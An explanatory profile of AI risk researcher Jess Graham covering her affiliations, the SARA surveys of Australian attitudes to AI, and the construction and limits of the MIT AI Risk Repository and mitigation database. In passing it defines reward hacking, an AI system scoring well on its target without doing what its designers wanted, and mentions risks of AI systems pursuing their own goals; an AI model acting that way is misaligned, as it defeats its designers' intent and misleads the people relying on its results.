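# Jess Graham: AI risk research at the University of Queensland, with Ready Research and MIT FutureTech

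## Who Jess Graham is and whom she works with

Jess Graham, who also goes by Jessica, is an Australian researcher who classifies and ranks the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). She works at the University of Queensland in Brisbane and is also affiliated with MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studies the technical and economic foundations of progress in computing. She has published nearly all her work with co-authors. The main pieces are a 2024 survey of what Australians think about AI, a public database of AI risks called the AI Risk Repository, a companion database of measures against those risks, and a 2026 study in which 272 experts judged which of the risks are most severe.

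AI risk here means the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence arising from the development, deployment or use of AI. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) took the core of that wording from the Society for Risk Analysis and applied it to development and deployment. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) added use. The definition is wide enough to cover both a hiring tool that treats women unfairly and a system that helps someone make a biological weapon. It also doesn't specify how likely or severe the occurrence must be, so an item on a list of AI risks may be a daily nuisance or an unlikely disaster. AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that guide decisions about AI, from a company's sign-off procedure to an international treaty.

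People who manage AI risk (compliance officers, auditors, regulators) usually start from an existing list of risks, but these lists are inconsistent. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean a model leaking its training data in one list and freedom from government surveillance in another. Graham mostly works on building a common list and then sorting it by urgency.

Some organisations use the results. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, based its set of controls partly on the Repository and the mitigation work, according to the *About Us* page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the MIT FutureTech project that maintains the databases. The International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science, also cites the work. However, the Initiative chose its own testimonials, and two of the people who supplied them, Ian Eisenberg of Credo AI and Madhulika Srikumar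 of the non-profit Partnership on AI, are co-authors of the 2026 expert study. This is decent evidence that people close to the project use its work, but not that anyone manages risk better as a result.

### Education and posts

Graham has a Bachelor of Psychological Sciences (Honours) from the University of Adelaide, according to *Jess Graham*, her three-sentence official biography from the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The biography gives no date for the degree, lists no doctorate, and mentions only one earlier piece of work, the survey of Australians, so she seems to be fairly early in her research career.

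The first dated record of her in the field is *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024), published on 11 March 2024. It presented the survey's results in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Her title in the byline is research officer. The survey ran in January and February of that year, so she had presumably joined the project by then or soon after.

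Graham's MIT affiliation is more recent than her Queensland one. The August 2024 preprint of the Repository paper lists her only under the University of Queensland. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the version published in the journal *Patterns* on 30 March 2026, also lists her under MIT FutureTech. This doesn't necessarily mean that she has a job at MIT or has moved to Massachusetts. Michael Noetel, a Queensland psychologist with the same two affiliations, describes his MIT position as "affiliate researcher".

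Her title has changed once since then. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Team*, an older staff list, describes her as a "research officer" at both institutions, and the newer list describes her as a "researcher". This could be a promotion, or the Initiative may just have standardized its titles. Between the same two lists, Noetel's title changed from "research methods specialist" to "senior researcher", as did that of Simon Mylius, the engineer who runs the Initiative's tracker of AI incidents, who had been "project leader".

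As of late 2026, Graham is a researcher with both institutions, and MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, describes her similarly. She is not one of the people who speak publicly for the project. In *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the university announced the expert study, quoted Noetel, Peter Slattery and Neil Thompson, and named Graham in the acknowledgements.

"Jess Graham" is not a rare name, so her ORCID, a permanent number that identifies a researcher, helps distinguish her work from that of others. Both the *Patterns* paper and the expert study list her number, 0009-0003-9650-2792, beside her name, which ties the two to one person. A psychology paper by a J. Graham without that number or a matching affiliation should not go on her record.

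### Ready Research

Graham's first work on AI brought her into contact with Ready Research, an Australian-led behavioural science group that designed and ran the 2024 survey with the University of Queensland. Slattery set up the group to pursue "critical but neglected research topics", according to his staff profile at BehaviourWorks Australia, a behaviour-change research unit at Monash University where he was a research fellow.

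Ready Research began with volunteers. It has an entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. The entry's edit history shows that an editor replaced the description "a group of volunteers who conduct behaviour science research" with a statement that the group provides research, training and communication services. The new wording was in place by 19 December 2022, when Slattery last edited the page. The description doesn't show who drew a salary, or from when.

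Ready Research now has two parts, a consulting team and an academic arm. According to its website, the academic arm is based at the University of Queensland under Noetel and uses psychology to help people make important decisions, to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and to improve global health. The group has not published a dated account of how the arm came to be at Queensland, but the most likely explanation is that Noetel works there.

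Nothing public shows that Graham was a member of Ready Research. The 2024 Repository preprint lists a Ready Research affiliation for Slattery, Alexander Saeri, Emily Grundy and Noetel, but not for Graham. The group's own site does not name her, and those same four people wrote all fifteen posts on its forum page. The posts are limited evidence, though, because they run from March 2022 to December 2023 and stop just before the survey, her first known project. It is safe to say only that she worked with Ready Research while the university employed her. There may have been little practical difference between working with the group and belonging to it, since the man who led its academic arm was also her senior colleague on the survey. In the later *Patterns* version, none of the ten authors still lists Ready Research as an affiliation.

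### The people around her

Five people recur alongside Graham, and four of them came through Ready Research.

Noetel is an associate professor of psychology at Queensland, and was a senior lecturer when the survey came out. He is the group's methods specialist, with a background in systematic reviews and structured ways of collecting expert opinion, and is the corresponding author on both the Repository paper and the expert study. In his University of Queensland staff profile, *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, he credits "my team" with building the survey and co-authoring the Repository, which suggests he sees the two as a single programme. He also chairs Effective Altruism Australia, a charity that directs money to global programmes.

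Saeri directs the MIT AI Risk Initiative. He has a doctorate in social psychology from Queensland and has long been interested in how organisations put good practice into effect. At the time of the survey he was a research project manager at the university. He was already writing on the EA Forum about what behavioural science could offer AI governance in December 2022, before the survey.

Slattery has a doctorate in information systems and is now at MIT FutureTech, where he leads the Initiative's dealings with outside users. He is first author of the Repository paper. Grundy, its third author, had earlier written for the forum about why people who want to work on AI safety often don't. The Initiative now lists her among its alumni, and she is not an author of the expert study.

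Thompson is the only one of these collaborators from outside the Ready Research circle. He directs MIT FutureTech, trained in business and public policy, computer science and statistics, and supervises the Initiative as its principal investigator. He also obtained the funding for the expert study.

Noetel, Saeri and Graham published their article on the survey in March 2024. The next month, the Repository team, which included those three, Slattery and Grundy, registered its research plan and ran its database searches, with Thompson's group at MIT as the host. Slattery probably made the connection to MIT. He founded Ready Research, and of its four people on the Repository, he is the only one whose sole affiliation in the *Patterns* version is MIT. This is a guess from the author lists, since no one involved has published an account of how the arrangement came about.

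### Who did what on the two papers

Because so much of Graham's work is joint, the best evidence of what she did herself is the contribution statement, a paragraph in which authors declare who did which part. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses CRediT, a standard vocabulary for such statements, while the Repository paper uses a looser set of headings. Graham's entries compare as follows.

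| Kind of work | AI Risk Repository | Expert study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conception | no | no |
| Methodology | yes | no |
| Investigation (data collection) | yes | yes |
| Data curation | no such heading | yes |
| Software | no such heading | yes |
| Analysis | yes | yes |
| Project administration | no | yes |
| First draft | no | no |
| Review and editing | yes | yes |

The change in author order looks dramatic, from fourth of 10 to second of 188, but most of it is an artefact. On the expert study, authors 5 to 187 run in alphabetical order from Ah-king to Ziosi, and many of them were members of the expert panel. The paper separates out a "core research team" of Saeri, Graham, Noetel, Slattery and Thompson. Second of five is the fairer description. It is still a step up from fourth of ten, though a small one: Slattery, the first author of the earlier paper, now comes after her, Grundy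 is no longer on the list, and Noetel was already behind her in fifth place. (Thompson is last on both, the usual place for a supervisor.)

On the expert study, 186 of the 188 authors have an "investigation" credit, so it reveals very little about Graham's role. Her formal analysis credit is more informative, because she shares it only with Noetel, whereas on the Repository she shared it with three others. She is the only person credited with software. She is also credited with project administration, alongside Saeri and Noetel; on the Repository, that credit went to Saeri, Noetel and Thompson. The survey ran in three rounds over three months, with summaries of the panel's answers sent to 272 people between rounds, so running it and keeping the data in order was a large part of the job.

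Graham seems to have gone from being one of several contributors to a review to being one of the two or three people who ran a study day to day. But she had a methodology credit on the Repository and has none on the expert study, where Noetel and Slattery hold it. She isn't credited with the original idea or the first draft on either paper, so it would be wrong to present her as the originator of either project.

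These statements don't record hours or distinguish someone who did most of a task from someone who helped with it. "Software" might mean building the questionnaire in Qualtrics (the online survey tool the team used), writing the analysis code, or both, and Saeri and colleagues disclose that language models helped with the code. The numbers don't always match, either. The methods section of the Repository paper lists five authors extracting risks from documents and seven working on the synthesis, while its contribution statement lists four people for data collection and four for analysis. Three authors sorted the risks into categories, and Graham may well have been one of them, but the paper doesn't identify them.

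## What the surveys of Australians asked and found

Graham's first known project was the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which the University of Queensland ran with Ready Research. It collected online responses from 1,141 adults living in Australia between 18 January and 5 February 2024. The team wanted evidence that governments and companies could act on, so it asked what people feared from AI and what they thought the government should do. A team member later estimated that the project took three people about two weeks of full-time work.

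The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which funds projects that support the effective altruism movement, paid for the survey. Many people in that movement think AI could cause a global catastrophe. The funding is a reason to look closely at how the team worded its questions, but it doesn't make the results wrong.

### From 1,141 people to a national estimate

The team recruited respondents from the Online Research Unit's panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys. It set quotas for gender, age group and state or territory, so the sample resembled the country in those three respects. It set no quota for education, but adjusted for it afterwards, along with sex, age and location, using multilevel regression with poststratification. This method uses an unrepresentative sample to produce an estimate for a whole population.

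1. Divide the population into cells, where each cell is one combination of sex, age group, state or territory, and education. Women aged 35 to 44 in Queensland with a degree might be one cell. The 2021 Census gives the number of people in each.
2. Fit a regression that predicts a person's answer from those four characteristics. For a yes/no question, a typical model is logit(p) = baseline + sex + age + state + education. Here p is the probability that someone in the cell says yes, and logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), which keeps p between 0 and 1.
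3. Use the regression to predict p for every cell, including cells with no respondents.
4. Average the predictions, weighting each cell by its Census count N. The national estimate is the sum of N × p over all cells, divided by the sum of N.

To see what the weighting does, suppose 100 people answer a question about whether Australia needs an AI regulator, and graduates are heavily over-represented among them.

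| Group (invented figures) | Respondents | Share saying yes | Share of population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree | 70 | 60% | 30% |
| No degree | 30 | 80% | 70% |

The raw result is 66%, because 42 graduates and 24 non-graduates said yes. The weighted result is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 80% = 74%.

The "multilevel" part deals with small groups. Suppose that only two of the non-graduates live in Tasmania, and both say yes. Taken alone, their answers would implausibly suggest that 100% of Tasmanians without degrees want a regulator. A multilevel model assumes that the states differ by a limited amount, which it estimates from the data. With only two Tasmanians, its estimate for them stays near the 80% for non-graduates in general, but with 200 it could move much further away. SARA needed something like this because dividing 1,141 people by age, sex, place and education leaves few people in many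 of the groups.

The method corrects only for the characteristics in the model. If people who join survey panels spend more time online, or have read more about AI, than others of the same age, sex, state and education, the estimate will be off and the confidence interval won't account for it. A random sample of 1,141 people would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and using an opt-in panel adds an error of unknown size. Readers can reasonably conclude from SARA that a large majority of Australians hold a particular view, but not that exactly 80% do.

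In his University of Queensland profile, Noetel describes SARA as "the largest study of how Australians perceive AI". It may be the largest in its range of questions, but the Australian polling company Roy Morgan got answers from more people, 3,543 adults, in a text-message survey about AI in October 2025.

### What people said in 2024

The team presented 14 possible harms from AI and asked people how concerned they were about each. People were most concerned about AI systems acting in ways that are unsafe, untrustworthy and out of line with human values. Job losses, cyber attacks, autonomous weapons and failures in critical infrastructure also ranked high. People were least concerned about AI-assisted surveillance and about bias and discrimination in decisions made by AI.

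People were split on AI as a whole. About 4 in 10 supported its development and 3 in 10 opposed it. When asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 4 in 10 said good and 4 in 10 said harm.

People agreed much more about the government's role. About 9 in 10 wanted a national body to regulate AI the way the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates medicines. The team also asked people to pick their top three priorities for the government from a list. The most popular choice was "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI". At least a quarter also picked each of these: safety audits before release, making companies liable for harm, preventing human extinction, reducing job losses, and making sure people know when AI produced something.

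Eight in 10 respondents agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. This wording is nearly identical to a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which many AI scientists and company heads signed. About one in three respondents thought AI was at least "moderately likely" to cause human extinction within 50 years. Respondents ranked AI as the third most likely cause of extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change but ahead of a pandemic or an asteroid.

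"Moderately likely" has no fixed meaning, so this last result can't be turned into a probability. Roy Morgan's survey offers a rough check. It found that 25% of people thought there was a risk that AI would wipe out humanity within two decades, up from 20% in August 2023, when Roy Morgan ran the question with the Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group. Roy Morgan's question differs from the earlier one in wording and time span, but in both surveys a sizeable minority, not a majority, took the idea seriously.

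A different problem with the ranking of harms is that some items were broader than others. An AI that is unsafe, untrustworthy and misaligned with human values could be causing almost any harm, including discrimination. "Dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" is also broad, and someone worried about chatbots giving teenagers bad advice could sensibly have picked it. The broadest item came top in both lists, so the survey is weaker evidence than it looks that Australians care more about catastrophes than about everyday harms. The high rankings of cyber attacks and autonomous weapons are better evidence because those items are specific.

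### The article in The Conversation

The clearest public statement of policy views under Graham's name is an article she signed with Noetel and Saeri in March 2024. They argue that the government was not planning to deal with the risks Australians consider most important. In January 2024 the government had published an interim plan to strengthen existing laws on privacy, online safety and disinformation, develop voluntary safety standards and voluntary labels for AI material, and set up an advisory body. They contrast this "targeted and voluntary approach" with the "regulation-first approach" that, on their reading of the survey, the public supports. They also list seven things the government could do.

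| Recommendation | Closest headline result in SARA 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| A safety lab able to audit or monitor the most advanced systems | None |
| A dedicated AI regulator | 86% in favour |
| Robust standards for responsible development | None |
| Independent audits of high-risk systems | At least 1 in 4 put pre-release audits in their top three priorities |
| Corporate liability and redress for harm | At least 1 in 4 put company liability in their top three |
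| More public money for AI safety research | None |
| Involving the public in AI governance | None |

The data show direct support for the regulator. They also show some support for audits and liability, and the level could be much higher than a quarter, since respondents could pick only three options and may have left out others they liked. The other four proposals reflect the authors' judgement about how to meet the public's concerns. The headline results don't show that Australians asked for these four, though they may be good ideas.

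Two-thirds of respondents supported a six-month pause in AI development so that regulators could catch up. Noetel and colleagues describe this as perhaps the most striking result, but they don't include a pause among their seven recommendations, so they were not simply passing on whatever the public wanted. Concluding that the government should adopt a policy because most people support it requires a further argument, either that governments should follow public opinion here or that the policy would work. The article mostly relies on the first.

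The article's account of the government's plan is also a bit unfair. It leaves out the interim response's mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings and for the development and use of the most advanced models. The team acknowledged these safeguards in its own briefing on the survey. Omitting them from the article makes the gap between the public and the government look wider than it was.

The article differs from the briefing in some smaller ways. It reports that 80% of Australians want to prevent "catastrophic risks" from advanced AI, where the briefing uses the word "extinction". The survey listed preventing catastrophic outcomes and preventing extinction as separate priorities. The article also puts AI "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war, though respondents had agreed only that it belongs "alongside" them. It reports that nine in ten want Australia to lead international efforts to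 regulate AI, while the briefing gives the figure as eight in ten.

The claims became less precise as other people repeated them. A later press release on Medianet, a distribution service, stated that "most respondents" chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes as what the government should focus on. The team had reported only that more people picked it than any other option, which doesn't require a majority.

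The article described public concern as growing, which a single survey can't establish, but later polling supports the claim. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports answers to a repeated question: 52% of Australians thought the risks to society outweighed the benefits in 2024, and 64% did in 2026. By November 2026 it was 65%, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026).

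### Did the questions make people sound more worried than they are?

When the team posted its results on the EA Forum, readers were mostly friendly but several were surprised. One had expected people to care more about job losses, AI pornography and bias than about catastrophe. Another worried that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt, because their answers were so close to the views of specialists in existential risk. (The experts in the 2026 study did put the chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years at 10% or more, according to the University of Queensland (2026).) The same reader found it odd that people who wanted a six-month pause also leaned towards supporting AI development.

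A member of the team replied that high numbers from the public were normal. In an earlier forecasting tournament, members of the public had put the risk of extinction from AI at about 5%, and most people are bad at distinguishing probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. The reader answered that SARA's results seemed to imply more than 5%. On the pause, the team member suggested that people can like a technology and still want the government to keep them safe from it, just as Australians support both buying nuclear-powered submarines and banning nuclear weapons. The team member also conceded that the team didn't know whether the answers would have changed "if we made the trade-offs more salient", for example by telling people what they would lose under a safety-first policy.

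Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that preventing extinction should be a priority or that AI needs a regulator. Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are shown, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Both effects would push up the 80% and 86% figures, but the published results don't show by how much. The team could have measured this by giving a random half of the sample a version of each question that spelled out the trade-offs.

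Acquiescence is less of a problem for comparisons. A general habit of expressing concern would raise the scores of all 14 harms and leave their order about the same, and someone who has to pick three priorities can't agree with everything. But people could only rank what the team had put on the list. *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024), a critique of public surveys about AI, describes a pilot in six countries that asked 282 people to explain in their own words how existing AI systems could benefit them and put them at risk. Open questions like these show what is already on people's minds, while SARA's list shows how people react to a risk once someone has mentioned it.

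### The 2025 survey

The second SARA did ask about trade-offs. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 80% of 933 Australians would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel is the only author of that article, and the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) cites a November 2025 technical report without naming its authors. Neither source shows that Graham worked on the survey.

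The "4,000 times" in the title compares AI with flying. Noetel gives no formula, but he equates AI risk with five Dreamliner crashes a day and puts aviation deaths at about 150 a year. At 330 people per plane, five crashes a day would kill about 600,000 people a year, which is 4,000 times 150. The 600,000 would be expected deaths, averaged over many years, from a catastrophe that may never happen. The lowest forecast he cites is a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100. At that probability, the multiple would be about 14,000 if a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people and about 1,400 if it killed a tenth of them. The multiple therefore depends heavily on the assumed death toll, which Noetel doesn't state.

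### A survey with a middle option

The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, commissioned a useful comparison. Talbot Mills Research questioned 2,010 adults online between 20 and 28 January 2026, and Calabrese (2026), in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, summarises the results. Minderoo isn't neutral either, since it used the survey to campaign for AI regulation. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) even states that "most" people think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, next to a figure of 46%. (The Lowy Institute's 64%, from about the same time, came from a question with only two possible answers, which probably explains some of the difference.)

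Minderoo's survey is most informative about regulation, because it offered a compromise. As worded in an earlier round (Minderoo Foundation, 2025), the options were strict rules "even if it slows down innovation", minimal rules that leave most things to the market, and a balanced approach with clear rules that still allow innovation. The balanced approach was the most popular in both rounds. When the 2026 survey removed that option, 69% chose strict rules. That is very close to the 72% in SARA 2025 who preferred managing risks when the only alternative was driving innovation.

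The two surveys agree where they asked similar questions, which is some reassurance about SARA's sample. But a choice between two options doesn't show how many people would prefer a compromise. The compromise option may have drawn support partly because it offered both protection and innovation without mentioning a trade-off. Most Australians seem to want clear rules for AI, but how much innovation they would give up to get them is much less certain.

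## How the AI Risk Repository and the mitigation database were built

In SARA, people could respond only to the 14 harms the team had listed. For Graham's next project, the AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues collected the general lists of AI risks they could find and sorted the risks in them, so that people using different lists could tell when they were talking about the same risk.

Psychologists call the underlying problem the jingle-jangle fallacy. "Jingle" means using one name for different things, as with the two meanings of "privacy". "Jangle" means using different names for one thing, as when some papers use "reward hacking" and others "proxy gaming" for much the same failure, in which an AI system scores well on its target without doing what its designers wanted. A company that compares two lists may therefore count one risk twice, or think it has covered a risk when it hasn't.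 Most earlier reviews chose their sources informally, and the few systematic ones covered only generative AI or artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can).

### Finding the frameworks

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for records that mentioned AI along with a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". To qualify, a document had to propose its own structured list of AI risks spanning several sectors and places. This ruled out, for example, a list of risks in medical diagnosis or a paper about one type of bias.

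Citation searches and early suggestions from experts brought the total to 17,288 records. To avoid reading them all, two reviewers used ASReview, a program that learns from its users' decisions.

1. The reviewers labelled 264 random records as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The program used these labels to predict which of the remaining records were most likely to be relevant, and showed the reviewer the most promising one.
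3. The reviewer labelled it, and the program updated its predictions.
4. The reviewer planned to stop after 50 irrelevant records in a row, as long as the screening had also covered more than 10% of the records, covered at least twice the expected number of relevant ones, and turned up four key papers that the team already knew about.

The condition about the key papers was not met. Three of them appeared, but a bug had made the program rank the fourth several thousand places further down. The reviewers switched to a different model, which put the missing paper among its first two suggestions. The check exposed this problem, but it only worked for papers the team already had. Other relevant papers may be among the 9,343 records that nobody screened.

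The team screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from citation searches and nine from experts. Experts and other contacts later suggested another 122 documents, and the team kept 31 of them, which brought the total to 74.

Of the 74 documents, 40 came from suggestions and only 21 from the database search. Some of the later additions are newer than the search, but not all. A 2023 UK government paper on the risks of the most advanced AI was added to the database only in December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Anyone could suggest a document through a public form, but many suggestions came from people who had written existing frameworks and the project's other contacts, so a framework from outside those circles probably had less chance of being included.

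The team also excluded documents that weren't in English. The 74 documents include work from China, such as a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, but risks people discuss mainly in other languages may be missing.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety research, paid for the Repository. Slattery and colleagues state that it had no role in the design or analysis. Because the entries come from other people's frameworks, a funder could have done little to influence their content. It could more easily have influenced which frameworks were included, though nothing suggests that it did.

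### Two ways to classify a risk

The team copied each risk into a database, keeping as close to the original wording as they could, and then sorted the risks using "best fit" framework synthesis. In this method, researchers pick an existing taxonomy, try to code their material with it, look at what doesn't fit, and revise the taxonomy until nearly everything does. This is quicker than creating categories from scratch, but the final categories reflect some of the original author's perspective. The team used the method twice because some authors had classified risks by how they come about and others by the harm they do.

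For causes, they started with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He crossed when an AI became dangerous (before or after deployment) with why (on purpose, by mistake, because of its environment, or independently), which gives eight paths to danger. When three members of the team tried this on real entries, they found it hard to decide what counted as a "cause", so they asked which actor was responsible instead. An outside expert then objected that an AI system used as a tool is no more an actor than a gun is, and "actor" became "entity". The resulting Causal Taxonomy has three variables:

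- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system makes the decision or takes the action that causes the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each variable also has an "other" value, for risks that fit both options or that their authors described too vaguely.

To classify harms, the team started with a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas of risk from language models. Saeri tested it on 100 risks at a time. The taxonomy had no good place for AI systems that malfunction or pursue their own goals, attacks on AI systems, or races between developers. The team added a seventh domain and several subdomains for these. The Domain Taxonomy now has 24 subdomains.

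| Domain | Subdomains | Share of all entries | Share of documents that mention it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| 3. Misinformation | 2 | 5% | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 73% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 52% |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% | 77% |
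| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 78% |

The example of a person using a language model to write fake political news shows how the two taxonomies work together. The table compares this example with two invented risks that sound similar.

| Risk | Entity | Intent | Timing | Subdomain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone uses a language model to write fake political news | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (domain 4) |
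| A chatbot wrongly tells a voter that a candidate has a criminal record | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment | False or misleading information (domain 3) |
| A developer carelessly trains a model on text full of false claims about elections | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment | False or misleading information (domain 3) |

Fake news doesn't belong under misinformation, because the team uses the "false or misleading information" subdomain for falsehoods that nobody meant to spread. When a risk fit more than one domain, the coder picked the most relevant one.

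Coders recorded what each author had written and tried not to infer anything, so the causal codes depend on phrasing. In the disinformation subdomain, they coded 72% of risks as caused by humans and 11% as caused by AI. Some of that 11% may describe AI systems acting alone, but an author who writes that "AI could flood elections with propaganda" may well be thinking of a human propagandist.

Only one person coded each risk, though the coders discussed some cases with the team. The reviewers agreed on 21 of 23 records in an early check, but they were deciding which documents to include, not how to classify risks. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people outside the team can use the taxonomies consistently. I think this is the most serious gap in the work, because a shared vocabulary is only useful if people apply it in the same way.

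 It would also be cheap to check: give the same 100 risks to several outsiders and see how often they agree.

Two subdomains have different numbers in the journal paper and on the Repository's public page, which can cause confusion when they are cited by number. The journal paper lists cyberattacks and weapons as 4.2 and fraud as 4.3. The public page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses these numbers.

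### Growth since 2024

The Repository held 777 risks from 43 frameworks when it launched in August 2024, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the two MIT bodies behind FutureTech. The team has since released three larger versions.

| Version | Frameworks added | Risks added | Total frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 43 |
| December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 56 |
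| April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 65 |
| December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 74 |

The March 2026 *Patterns* paper gives the total as 1,725 risks. The rounded additions come to somewhat more, and the team doesn't explain the difference. Slattery and colleagues describe a review cycle of two updates a year, but as of August 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's resource index lists nothing newer than the December 2025 version.

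The paper at one point calls these 1,725 "distinct risks", which is misleading. The team counted both categories and subcategories, and it counted a risk again each time another framework listed it. Unfair discrimination, for instance, appears in 63% of the documents. The total also depends on how finely authors divide their subject. The original 43 frameworks contributed about 18 entries each, and the nine from April 2025 contributed more than 60 each. The number of distinct risks is certainly much smaller than 1,725, but nobody has worked it out.

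### What the counts show

The team could code 86% of the entries by cause and 87% by domain. Most of the rest were too vague or didn't describe a risk. One framework, for example, listed "Governance - Regulation" without explaining what could go wrong.

Of the risks coded by cause, 42% were attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. In the frameworks, 62% of risks were placed after deployment and 13% before it, while the rest spanned both stages or were unclear.

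The first pair of figures does not measure how much AI and humans are each to blame. At launch, the shares were 51% for AI and 34% for humans, which ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* summed up as "it's the machine's fault". AI's share has since fallen by nine percentage points, most likely because the newer frameworks describe risks differently.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the split to design interventions, with training requirements for human-caused risks and technical standards for AI-caused ones. This seems doubtful because coders attributed 71% of unfair discrimination risks to AI, even though people choose the training data and decide where to use the system.

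The timing figures also need careful reading, because the team counted a product as deployed only when end users, rather than just developers, were using it. A model that causes harm while its developer is using it internally would count as a pre-deployment risk. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much focus on the period after release could hide threats from development, but they concede that they lack the evidence on frequency and severity needed to judge the right balance.

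The most useful finding is that a typical framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. A company that relies on a single framework will probably miss some risks. Any one framework was likely to look incomplete, because the team designed the subdomains to hold the contents of all the frameworks together. Some authors also had a narrow purpose. Toby Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for example, were writing about extreme risks and covered two subdomains.

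Counts like these measure how much attention each risk gets. Competitive dynamics between developers appear in 21% of documents but account for 1% of entries. Risks from several AI systems interacting appear in 7% of documents but account for 3% of entries, probably because one of those documents, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, is entirely about them. The welfare of AI systems appears in just two documents. The Repository doesn't record how likely or severe any risk is, a gap that the later expert study was meant to fill.

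### The mitigation database

The team released a first database of mitigations in July 2025. A mitigation is an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, such as testing a model before release or protecting employees who report safety problems. The team released a paper about the database, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, in December. Graham is third of the paper's seven authors.

The team built the mitigation database much more quickly than the Repository. They picked 13 well-known documents from 2023 to 2025, mostly from American, British and European institutions, rather than searching systematically. They extracted 831 mitigations, grouped those from the first four documents, and revised the groups three times as they added more. The final taxonomy has 4 categories and 23 subcategories.

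| Category | Mitigations | Largest subcategory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management (125) |
| Technical and security | 101 | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Operational process | 295 | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Risk disclosure (44) |

These add up to 815. The other 16 mitigations didn't fit anywhere. Some, such as "safety culture", are hard to turn into a specific action.

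Two government documents supplied 45% of the database, with 203 mitigations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and 170 from the UK's technology department. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how those two bodies divided up their advice. Only nine mitigations concern model alignment, meaning technical methods for making AI systems follow human values and intentions. The team highlighted this, but it's weak evidence that alignment is neglected, since researchers probably publish most alignment methods in technical papers rather than in lists of measures for organisations.

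The taxonomy also reproduces some of the confusion it was meant to clear up. All 13 documents recommend risk management, but they use the term for anything from updating purchasing checks to a formal engineering analysis of how a system could fail. The team points out that a company could call almost anything that identifies or reduces a risk "risk management". The taxonomy's own risk management category overlaps with several others, and the team wants to split it.

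A bigger limitation for users is that many mitigations have no stated risk, so someone worried about deepfakes can't simply look up what to do about them. The database also has no information on cost or effectiveness. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool for exploring the Initiative's databases together, which may help people find relevant measures but can't show which ones work.

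### Why language models were unreliable at extraction

The team had planned to rely heavily on language models, but partway through they found that the models sometimes missed mitigations, merged several into one, or invented some that weren't in the document. They then went back through the documents by hand, according to the July release of *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*.

Omissions are especially hard to catch, because someone has to read the whole document to find a missing mitigation, and the model was supposed to save that work. Classification is easier to check, because a person can compare a proposed category with one short description. The models were more useful for classification, though a team member still reviewed every suggestion.

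For extraction, the team used Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, both released in the first half of 2025. Their experience is a good reason to check a model's work, but because they give no error rates, it is weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 would make the same mistakes.

### An extension from real incidents

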